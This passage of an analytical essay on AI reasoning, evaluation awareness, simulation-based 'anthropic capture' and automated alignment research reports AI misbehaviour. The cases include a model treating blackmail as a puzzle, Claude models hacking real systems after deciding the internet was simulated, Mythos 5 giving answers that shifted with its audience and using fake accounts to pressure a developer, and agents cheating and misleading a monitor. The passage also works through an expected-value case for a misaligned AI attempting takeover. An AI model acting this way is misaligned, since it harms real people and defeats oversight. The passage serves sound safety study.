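The experts' agreement is some evidence against the second step of Dai's argument. On a sample of 52 critiques, they resolved most of their large disagreements after seven or eight hours of meetings. In one case, they agreed on a critique's strength while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was right. Individual philosophical arguments may therefore be easier to check than they seem. But the group was small, and the researchers acknowledged that other raters might have agreed less. Even an AI that judged every argument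 about Sleeping Beauty correctly would still have to decide which side has the better case overall.

In 2024 Oesterheld and others published a set of questions about reasoning in problems like Newcomb's. Cooper and colleagues grouped it with datasets that test whether models know what a given theory recommends, or measure which approach they favour. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand different views about the nature and sources of law and can apply them in legal reasoning. A model could answer all these questions correctly and still choose the wrong theory when it had to act.

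### A special case of a general problem?

A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* argued that Dai was focusing too narrowly on philosophy. Models that learn from human approval may become convincing rather than correct in any subject that is hard to judge, including economic policy. If researchers learned to reward honest and competent reasoning in general, philosophy would benefit too. The commenter also thought people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and refuse to give it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics.

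Dai replied that the world can probably recover from bad economic policies. He said he was quite uncertain about many of the commenter's other points, and that this uncertainty left a lot of room for risk.

The objection is correct that much of the work would be the same, but researchers develop general methods on problems whose answers they know. They cannot confirm that a method makes models more accurate about ethics in the way they can for chemistry, and the results for extended reasoning show that a large gain in one kind of subject may not carry over to the other. Some research specifically on philosophy therefore seems necessary, if only to find out whether the general methods work there.

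People also might not notice bad philosophy. In another discussion, Dai distinguished AI that clearly fails at philosophy from AI that appears to succeed but produces persuasive errors. He worried that modest improvements could lead people to trust AI too early. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research, cites studies suggesting that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could write text comparable to that of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. It adds that the imitation is particularly convincing to non-specialists. Most people who decide how much authority to give an AI will be non-specialists.

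### How many philosophical mistakes would be fatal?

An alignment researcher told Dai that we would probably need to solve only a few new philosophical problems to prevent the most serious misalignment. The researcher thought many questions about rationality and decision theory were really about a model's capabilities, and that questions about which beings deserve moral concern could wait.

Dai answered that even a short list could be a big problem. If a wrong answer in decision theory would lose much of the universe's potential value, it does not matter whether we call the question alignment or capability. He also doubted that the question of moral status could wait, because people or AI systems would soon argue that AIs deserve legal rights.

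Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, largely agrees in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that few philosophical errors are fatal. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe, from whether a remark was dishonest to hotly debated political issues. Recognising that the most dangerous things an AI might do are wrong, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, doesn't require sophisticated philosophy. When a well-behaved AI is unsure about a philosophical question, it can often ask people.

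Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. A highly capable AI that gives advice will constantly influence people, and has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Some kinds will be new, and some may be too complicated for people to understand, so the AI cannot always ask them. Asking may also influence them. Carlsmith thinks this problem is more urgent than, for example, policy on space colonisation, because the AI systems that help with alignment research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

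Dai and his critics are partly answering different questions. There may well be only a few philosophical problems that could lead to a takeover, and these count towards p, the risk from misalignment. Far more could lead an aligned civilisation to waste its future, which is part of q. So someone can accept Carlsmith's point about takeover and still think q is large.

### Will competence come with capability?

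*Can AI do philosophy?*, which Matthew Adelstein (the blogger Bentham's Bulldog) wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, gives the most developed case for optimism. He points out that humans seem to know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe did not come into existence five minutes ago, already looking old. Evolution selected humans for general intelligence, and philosophical ability came with it, even though people were never selected for correct answers to Newcomb's problem. The same might happen as developers build superintelligence, particularly if they also train it to reason clearly about philosophy.

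He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build an AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AI falls short of that, he thinks it is likely to get closer than humans. Current models seem to him better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students.

The 2026 post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes a view that would support optimism about AI's ability to do philosophy. Williamson, a philosopher, thinks philosophy differs much less from other sciences than many people believe. He classes it with mathematics, as a science but not a natural science. If he is right, methods that make AI good at the other sciences are more likely to work for philosophy too.

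Bentham's Bulldog also describes two ways to improve the odds. One is an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers assess AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, rather than on whether the philosophers agree with them. Developers use these assessments to train better systems, which then assess the next generation, and so on. This relies on people often being able to recognise philosophy better than their own, as readers of a great philosopher can.

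The danger is that errors build up from one generation to the next. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, those standards would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. Forethought's Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein, doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several superintelligent AIs with different approaches to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would see which did best in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about philosophy.

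This would rule out approaches that are bad at everything. But two AIs could forecast elections equally well and disagree about whether animals matter, because forecasting elections doesn't require answering that question. Adelstein admits that moral questions may come down to having the right intuitions to begin with, and suggests looking for conclusions that very different methods all reach. Such agreement would be reassuring if the systems were independent, but systems that had all learned from the same human writing might share its mistakes.

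Carlsmith also expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of good philosophy, though perhaps not early enough to help with safety research. He thinks it will be harder to make an AI disposed to use that ability in ways we would endorse. A superintelligence could know how thoughtful people would extend their idea of manipulation to a new situation, and still extend it differently. In ethics there may be no single correct method that every intelligent being would discover, so an AI might have to learn how humans in particular reflect, as a child picks up a culture.

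If Carlsmith is right, an AI could make some philosophical mistakes even though it already knows what people would conclude, so correcting its beliefs about their conclusions would change nothing. The belief-correcting test would classify such a failure as misalignment, even though the AI never wanted power and thought it was doing good.

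## What can go wrong when an AI thinks it may be in a simulation?

An AI with good values may still do serious harm if it misjudges whether its surroundings are real. It might attack a company or give away a planet because it thought nobody real would suffer.

An AI may mistake real surroundings for a test set up by its developers, or mistake a test for real life. Current models do both. In theory, a far more capable AI might also conclude that its whole universe is probably a simulation, run by someone who wants to influence it. An agent can check clues such as security certificates to help it tell a test from real life, but no clue could settle whether its whole universe is simulated, because a good enough simulation would contain the same clue.

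### How well models can spot a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition, or belief, that someone is testing it. Companies decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing how it behaves. The results are weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange was meant to get a task done or to measure performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

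The researchers then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and telling them apart perfectly gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the company's older models.

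These figures show what models can do when asked, but not how often they wonder about it unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the figures as an upper limit on awareness, assuming that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. For unprompted awareness, they cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the share of cases in which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

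The measure also depends only on how a model ranks the transcripts, so a model could score well while calling many real conversations tests. In a smaller experiment, six models judged transcripts of real coding sessions, and about half of their answers called the session a test. The questions may have prompted the models to suspect a test, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

Even a much lower rate would be a problem, because tests are rare among a released model's conversations. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a model recognises 80% of tests but mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests (these numbers are invented). Out of a million conversations, it would correctly identify 800 tests and mistake 199,800 real conversations for tests, so more than 99% of its suspicions would be wrong.

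### Suspicion can improve behaviour or make it worse

People usually worry that a model will behave better when it notices it is being tested, which would make it look safer than it is. A Google DeepMind team found that the effect on Gemini depended on what Gemini thought the test was for.

The team used three sets of scenarios. In the first, an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, and blackmail is the only way to stop him. In the second, the model has 15 chances to find a number between 1 and 1,024 using hints that are wrong 30% of the time, but it can cheat by opening the file that contains the answer. The third has 40 workplace tasks that conflict with ethics, such as completing patient records before an audit when some of the data does not exist.

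A separate AI model read Gemini's reasoning and judged whether Gemini had seen through the scenario, and what it thought was going on.

| What Gemini took the scenario for | Unethical actions, compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap meant to make it break safety rules | Fewer |
| A test of its ethics or safety | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of its abilities | More |
| A simulation, story or role-play | More |

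In one blackmail run, Gemini decided that the details it had read were a "classic puzzle setup" and that blackmail was the solution. Across all scenarios, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly recognised that the situation was contrived as it did overall. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handled these scenarios in the way the researchers intended.

Google DeepMind did not show that the puzzle interpretation caused the bad behaviour. Gemini might have chosen the unethical action first and then called the scenario a puzzle to justify it. The team thought this unlikely because researchers usually grade such tests on what a model does, so the excuse would not help Gemini pass.

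Bad behaviour in a test may therefore overstate the danger a model poses in real use, and good behaviour may understate it, which makes it harder to estimate the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from test results. This does not excuse Gemini, because a model that treats an ethical conflict as a puzzle during a test may do the same when a real problem looks like one.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

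Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, sometimes made the opposite mistake, treating real life as a test or a story. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to the model a day early and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. The model accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it could look up the date.

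Internet access did not always stop Gemini 3 from doubting that its situation was real. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a newsletter writer asking the model to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. In its reasoning, the model treated the newsletter as fiction because its instructions gave a date in November 2025 and it believed that GPT-5 was not a real model. In another chat, the writer asked it to find recent news stories and later asked whether it was in an evaluation. In its reasoning, the model then denied that Gemini 3 existed.

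These are anecdotes, and an AI that edits a newsletter while believing it is fiction may not do serious harm. But people always use a model after its training data ends. If the model treats an unfamiliar date as proof that a situation is invented, it will tend to conclude that all of its real work is invented.

The same post found that Gemini 3 could reproduce a string of characters that the makers of a well-known set of tests had included to help developers keep them out of training data. It concluded that Google had probably trained the model on many tests. This might be one reason the model expected to be in a test, although the post does not establish the connection.

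### What Anthropic's models believed

An unfamiliar date also played a part in one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Before Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, it reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026, and partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections.

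The prompts had encouraged this conclusion. They told the models that they were in a simulation and did not limit where the models could look for the secret information they had to find.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revises the company's first explanation, that the models had mainly acted on false beliefs, and assesses the three models separately. It also reports a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

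Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test. It hardly ever questioned this assumption. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The unreleased research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing and debating whether the internet was real, but answered the question badly. During the incident, it interpreted only 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, whereas a separate copy looking at the same evidence one piece at a time interpreted 66% of it that way. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of the debate, the model concluded that it was in a simulation.

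Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, the model said they might in as many as 88% of its answers. By the time it published, that share had fallen almost to zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question promised that the operators would not read its answer, and 13% of the time otherwise.

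No one can say with confidence what Mythos 5 believed. Its answers depended on who it thought was listening, so at least some of them were unreliable evidence of its beliefs. The evidence also comes mainly from Anthropic's own investigation, although METR has agreed to carry out an independent one.

The need to finish the task seems to have influenced the research model's beliefs. Its original target shut down partway through, and it had no way to give up. In replays where Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding the target gone. In other replays, the researchers showed it unmistakable evidence that the internet was real. It then left the real systems alone, but it always looked for another target that might be simulated.

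An AI that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

### Have newer models learned to behave better?

In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. The newer models caused harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so the experiment does not show what they would have done on the real internet.

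XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test.

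If training improved the models, the same methods may make the next ones safer. But if the models only noticed the test, developers have learned little about how they will behave elsewhere, and more tests that models can recognise will not show which explanation is right.

### A simulated universe

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument extends the doubt to everything. Suppose it is possible to build detailed simulations of people like us. Bostrom argued that at least one of the following must then be true:

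- almost no civilisations last long enough to build them;
- almost none of the civilisations that could build them choose to run many; or
- almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in one.

The argument does not establish which possibility is true. But an AI that accepted the last one, and had no evidence that it was an exception, would conclude that it was probably simulated.

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) tells a story in which this conclusion leads to disaster. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It has no wishes of its own and always tries to predict what people will observe after each possible decision. When an alien civilisation demands territory, people ask the oracle how likely their president is to be satisfied ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if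 they give in.

By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice, because humans would almost certainly win and the demands are unjust. But the oracle reasons as follows:

1. It is cheap to simulate an oracle answering an important question, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for every real one.
2. It is therefore probably simulated.
3. A likely reason to run such simulations is to influence real oracles that reason in exactly this way.
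4. The aliens' values are probably more common among civilisations than human values are, so the simulators probably favour the aliens.
5. The simulators will therefore show it a satisfied president if it recommends giving in, and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war.

The oracle answers that giving in is more likely to satisfy the president. If the oracle is not in a simulation, humanity gives up planets because the oracle's advice was honest but wrong.

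This is an example of anthropic capture, in which someone gains influence over an AI by giving it reason to think it is probably in a simulation run by someone with particular wishes. The simulators can influence the real oracle without contacting it, as long as it expects them to exist and works out what they would want.

The aliens' demands are just one possible target. Matolcsi suggests that all possible simulators would want people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and then serves those values.

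### Why Matolcsi blames probabilities without stakes

One problem is that the oracle and the people it advises have different evidence. The simulation that needs the least computation contains only the oracle and what it observes. In Matolcsi's story, when a farmer whose planet the aliens are taking over protests that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to fool an oracle, the oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed.

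Agreeing on the probabilities would not be enough to fix this. The resources needed to simulate everyone on Earth might still be small compared with the benefit of influencing a whole universe, so the people and the oracle might both conclude that they were simulated. Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was to ask for probabilities at all. A real decision about the aliens determines what happens to a large part of the universe, while the same decision in a simulation that uses few resources affects only the small world the simulators have provided.

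Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for every real one, and the real decision matters a trillion times as much as each simulated one (these numbers are invented). The oracle is then almost certain that it is simulated, but the real decision still matters a million times as much as all the simulated ones combined.

The next table applies this to the oracle's question, on the assumption that a real president would be 90% likely to be satisfied with war and 10% likely to be satisfied with giving in.

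| | War | Giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of satisfaction in the real case | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of satisfaction in each simulated case | 0% | 100% |
| Overall chance of satisfaction | 0.00009% | 99.99991% |
| Satisfaction weighted by stakes | 900 billion | 100.001 billion |

An oracle that reports only the overall chance will recommend giving in. Taking the stakes into account makes war about nine times as good as giving in, which matches the conclusion from ordinary reasoning.

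Matolcsi applies the same method to himself. He thinks he is probably in a short-lived simulation whenever he writes about simulations, but he would not bet $100 on it, because if he won, the simulation would be about to end and the money would be worthless. He recommends that people who want to do good act much as if the world is real.

The result depends on how the stakes in the real case compare with the number of simulated copies. With a quintillion simulated oracles for every real one, the simulated cases would outweigh the real case by a million to one, and the method would recommend giving in. Matolcsi expects real decisions to outweigh simulated ones overall because a real universe can hold far more than a simulation run with few resources. If simulators offered something large enough to change the calculation, he would regard it as a fair deal, not a trick.

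Weighting by stakes may leave an AI open to another kind of manipulation. A commenter on the post raised Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands $5 and threatens an astronomically large harm. If there is no limit to how much a harm can count, a large enough threat can outweigh any doubt about whether the stranger is telling the truth. An AI that used expected values to avoid capture by simulators would therefore need a way to handle tiny probabilities of enormous harm, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

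### How the Solomonoff prior comes in

Matolcsi wrote the story to simplify an older argument by Paul Christiano about the Solomonoff prior. The prior is a formal rule for deciding how likely explanations are before seeing any evidence. It treats each explanation as a computer program that could produce the observations, and halves the program's weight for every extra bit of length. A program of 100 bits starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with 110 bits. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, but researchers use it as an ideal model of prediction that favours simple explanations.

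According to Matolcsi, Christiano claims that the prior is "malign". A short program can describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings eventually appear. Those beings might work out that someone elsewhere was using the prior to make an important decision. They could then produce the observations that person had seen so far, followed by whatever would lead to the decision they wanted. They would do this in a part of their universe that was very easy to describe, so that the explanation stayed short and the prior gave it a lot of weight.

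Matolcsi argues that this is the oracle's reasoning with a different way of counting.

| | Oracle story | Solomonoff version |
|---|---|---|
| Which simulators seem most likely | Those in large universes, who can afford a lot of computing | Those in universes with short descriptions |
| Why their simulations outweigh reality | They run very many | They may run only one, in a place that is easy to describe |

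An infinite universe may contain infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so their ratio is undefined. The Solomonoff version solves this problem, which the story leaves out, by giving each oracle a weight so that the weights add up to a finite total. But any predictor that expects there to be enough simulated copies of itself could reason the same way, so replacing the Solomonoff prior with another formula would not necessarily remove the danger.

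### Would a good reasoner be taken in?

Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, considered an AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation and might make tens of thousands of errors as a result. He agreed that this would be dire, but called it a failure of learning. He thought that a well-built AI should have learned that it was not in a simulation after wrongly predicting a hundred times that it was.

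Suppose an AI starts with odds of 99,999 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and expects simulators to interfere visibly with half of the outcomes it predicts. An outcome without interference is then twice as likely in the real world as in a simulation, so each one halves the odds that the AI is simulated. After 17 such outcomes, the AI would think it is more likely to be in the real world.

Matolcsi's oracle would not learn this way, because it expects interference only after the decisive question. Until then, its experience would be the same in a simulation as in the real world, so it would have no reason to change its estimate of the odds that it is in a simulation. Christiano's reply is therefore more convincing for an AI that makes many small predictions than for one that advises on a single irreversible decision. He recognised the danger in the second case too, and warned that it would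 be very hard to ensure that a few errors could do no damage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether an AI that believed it was in a simulation would be mistaken. Distant superintelligences would have a good reason to simulate an AI if it would let them influence it whenever it correctly predicted that they were doing so. The belief would then be true, so a method that only removed false beliefs would not help.

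Christiano replied that calling such beliefs true or false takes too much philosophy for granted. In his view, the critical mistake is counting every observer equally and assuming that one could be any of them. A good learning system would also consider simple prediction methods that reject the simulation argument, and keep some confidence in them. Choosing between these views means deciding how to treat one's own existence as evidence, the question that divides halfers from thirders in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

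Commenters on Matolcsi's post objected that even an AI that was sure it was in a simulation might have no idea what the simulators wanted. For every simulator who favoured the aliens, another might favour humans. If these possibilities cancelled out, the AI would have no reason to change its answer.

Matolcsi answered that a superintelligence with enough computing power could probably learn something about which values are common, so the possibilities would not cancel out exactly. But he admitted he had low confidence that most simulations of an oracle would exist to influence others. An oracle simulated for entertainment or historical research would have no reason to recommend surrender.

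Developers may also be able to avoid the problem by choosing the oracle's aim. One commenter suggested an oracle that tried to give accurate answers to its makers in the real world, regardless of how well its predictions turned out in simulations. It could think it was almost certainly simulated and still answer as though it were real. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI such a precise aim, so this approach would turn part of the epistemic problem into an alignment problem.

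### Could doubt restrain a misaligned AI?

Some people hope that the same uncertainty could be useful, because a misaligned AI with a chance to seize power might hold back if it suspected that its developers were testing it. One proposal is to train models to always suspect that they are being tested.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a takeover attempt during a test at 0, and cooperation at 10 whether or not it is in a test (these values are invented). It should then cooperate when it thinks the chance of a test is above 90%.

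But cooperating in a test may gain the AI nothing. If the test ends after an hour and its developers delete that copy, cooperating and attempting a takeover are both worth 0 in the test. Only the real case then affects the choice, and there a takeover is worth ten times as much as cooperating. The AI should therefore attempt a takeover even if it is 99.9% sure that it is in a test. Weighting by stakes protected the oracle from manipulation, but here it removes a misaligned AI's reason for restraint.

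An AI that doubted whether its world was real could still hold back if it expected simulators to reward good behaviour with something it valued highly. Matolcsi thinks the possibility of such bargains is a reason to avoid irreversibly destroying other species and cultures, and he recommends the same caution to any AI that might conquer humanity. Whether an AI would take this advice depends on how likely and how valuable it thought the reward was.

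Among current models, Gemini behaved better when it thought it was in a safety test or a trap, but worse when it thought it was in a puzzle or a simulation. The newer Claude models took harmful actions only after describing their surroundings as simulated. A developer who trained a model to suspect a test would therefore have to control what kind of test it suspected, and the model might cause real harm if it mistook a real situation for a puzzle or a simulation.

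### What deserves work now

Matolcsi concluded that his argument probably does not matter in the real world, "at least in the intermediate term". Building a truthful oracle is hard, and basing decisions on its predictions is dangerous, for more ordinary reasons. In the comments he agreed that current training methods would not produce an oracle like the one in his story.

His judgement is a good reason to put anthropic capture well below evaluation awareness. The oracle causes a disaster only if it reasons about distant simulators, has some idea of their wishes, ignores the stakes and gives advice that people follow on an irreversible decision. If each of these had a 10% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000, though the 10% is an invented figure. The loss could be enormous, so it might still be useful for a few people to study the problem, particularly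 if their work also improves decision theory or the foundations of probability.

People can get some protection without settling the philosophical questions about simulation. Christiano noted that more ordinary failures require similar safeguards against a small number of errors. If people never let a single AI prediction decide something irreversible, they are safer both from an oracle that thinks it is simulated and from one that has made a mistake.

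AI models' mistakes about whether they are being tested are already causing harm, and several remedies take little effort. Developers can isolate test environments properly, tell models which systems they may touch and let them abandon a broken task. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Companies have strong reasons to make these changes themselves.

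It is much harder to find out how a model behaves when it thinks its actions are real. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness alongside safety results, so readers know how easily models could have recognised the tests. The measure would show where the evidence is weak, but researchers would still need tests that models cannot distinguish from real work, or ways to detect a model's beliefs without relying on what it says.

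## Does work on AI reasoning also reduce misalignment?

Epistemic work can also raise or lower the risk of misalignment, an effect that the earlier comparison of p and q left out. Better reasoning might reduce misalignment in three ways. AI systems could give better advice to the people who decide how to develop AI, warn them against an uncontrolled acceleration, and do alignment research that is correct, not just plausible.

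### Better decisions about AI development

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". The vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to take over, but Finnveden thinks many of them underestimate the chance that it will. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger, his estimate of the chance of a takeover would more than halve.

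Finnveden hopes AI can improve those beliefs. He distinguishes understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy and philosophy, from building new technology, which includes coding, biology and AI research. Building usually gives quicker and clearer feedback, so AI may get better at it sooner. He suspects, but is not confident, that it would be safer for understanding to advance faster.

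In forecasting, for example, AI systems could write questions about tomorrow's news, other systems could answer them, and others could mark the answers the next day. Forecasts of events up to a year ahead would produce less data, but enough to show which kinds of reasoning tend to succeed. Beyond a year there would be almost no results to learn from, so people would have to apply lessons from the shorter forecasts. Researchers could also train a model only on old text and ask it what happened next. This is hard because publishers update old web pages, and the changes can give away the answer.

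All this helps only if bad decisions come from bad information. Suppose two companies know that racing each other carries a 20% risk of a takeover, but each expects the other to race anyway. A better forecast would not change what either does unless they could also agree not to race and check that the other is complying. People may also ignore good information, as OpenAI did with several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

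Finnveden acknowledges that political and self-serving incentives distort people's beliefs. Among other things, he suggests winning support for new forecasting methods early, while people still expect the results to agree with their views. He also suggests giving companies, governments and opposition parties access to the best tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

### An adviser that recommends stopping

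In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do so even faster, and their abilities soon far exceed those of humans. Some people hope that a system with good strategic judgement would advise against starting one. It might recognise that neither it nor its developers understood alignment or philosophy well enough to control the result, and help persuade people to pause. Someone who was fairly confident that near-human AI would be aligned, but worried about later, more capable systems, might therefore choose to work on AI's strategic judgement.

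The AI might also have a selfish reason for caution. If it helps to build a more capable successor that it cannot align, that successor may not share its preferences. This could make even a slightly misaligned AI reluctant to continue the work, although it would be protecting its own aims and not necessarily people's.

The plan could fail in several ways:

- Developers have a commercial reason to train away a model's doubts about AI development.
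- A model that has learned to please its users may tell an ambitious executive what the executive wants to hear. A good adviser would need something more like a doctor's duty to a patient, which sometimes means giving unwelcome advice.
- Different models may give different advice, so that some groups slow down while others race ahead.

The last problem could undo the benefit of good advice. If every company believed that an intelligence explosion would be disastrous, each would be willing to pause as long as the others did. But if one company concluded from its model's advice that the danger was small, it would have a reason to continue whatever the others did, and the others would have less reason to wait.

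This hope is about future systems and assumes that the advisers are already fairly well aligned. Good judgement of this kind could therefore reduce the risk from later AI systems, but not from the advisers themselves.

### Research that a computer can score

Alignment may come to depend on AI's reasoning. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith argues that learning how to build superintelligence safely might take a huge amount of work, and that people would be too slow and too few to do it once AI was speeding up the rest of AI development. He recommends aiming first for an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which people could then use to help with the harder job of aligning a superintelligence.

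An AI that could do such research and didn't want to sabotage it might still do it badly. It might cheat on the tests that developers use to judge its work, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge. Carlsmith is optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which people have to judge almost entirely by thinking about whether it is right.

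In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied work that a computer can score. They chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, reward hacking and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open model. The agents wrote the code, tried each method for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared their results. The rules forbade them to train on test questions, copy a stronger model's answers or significantly damage the target model's general abilities.

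A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The total score fell to zero if any one test showed no improvement.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's results on a test that the researchers had hidden from the agents. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and their proposals covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

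The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People could not test or revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually they resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported as best came from these 39 attempts.

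In an early trial on a much more capable model, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was slightly less capable than the model it retrained, so this is some evidence that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one.

Two of the ten failures, hallucination and concealing uncertainty, are closer to epistemic failure than to misalignment. The same agents could work on both if they had a test to improve on. But they could make progress by trying many methods and keeping whichever scored best, so it is unclear how well they would do on questions without a score.

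### Research that needs judgement

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions from two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing time for each question. The researchers behind the unpublished papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

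The agents did the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and fixing all but one of the technical faults they met. Their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of weak results from small or artificial datasets. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

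AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered the whole approach. One agent tested a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. One author called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Their failures therefore look more like bad reasoning than wrong aims, and an agent that reasoned better about evidence would probably have done better research.

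Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems, but they haven't yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

Judgement will probably matter even more in alignment than in other research. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that research on making AI more capable might be easier to automate, because its success eventually shows up in measures such as revenue. People have to judge alignment with their own fallible reasoning, and a serious mistake could leave them no chance to try again. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible. Another commenter pointed out that people can usually confirm a gap that an AI finds in a paper, but cannot easily confirm its report that nothing is missing.

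### Convincing results that are wrong

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could lead people to release a dangerous model even if none of the AIs doing the research was scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe. Nobody can test this directly by giving a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe, so the researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and decide how much it shows about the model's behaviour after release.

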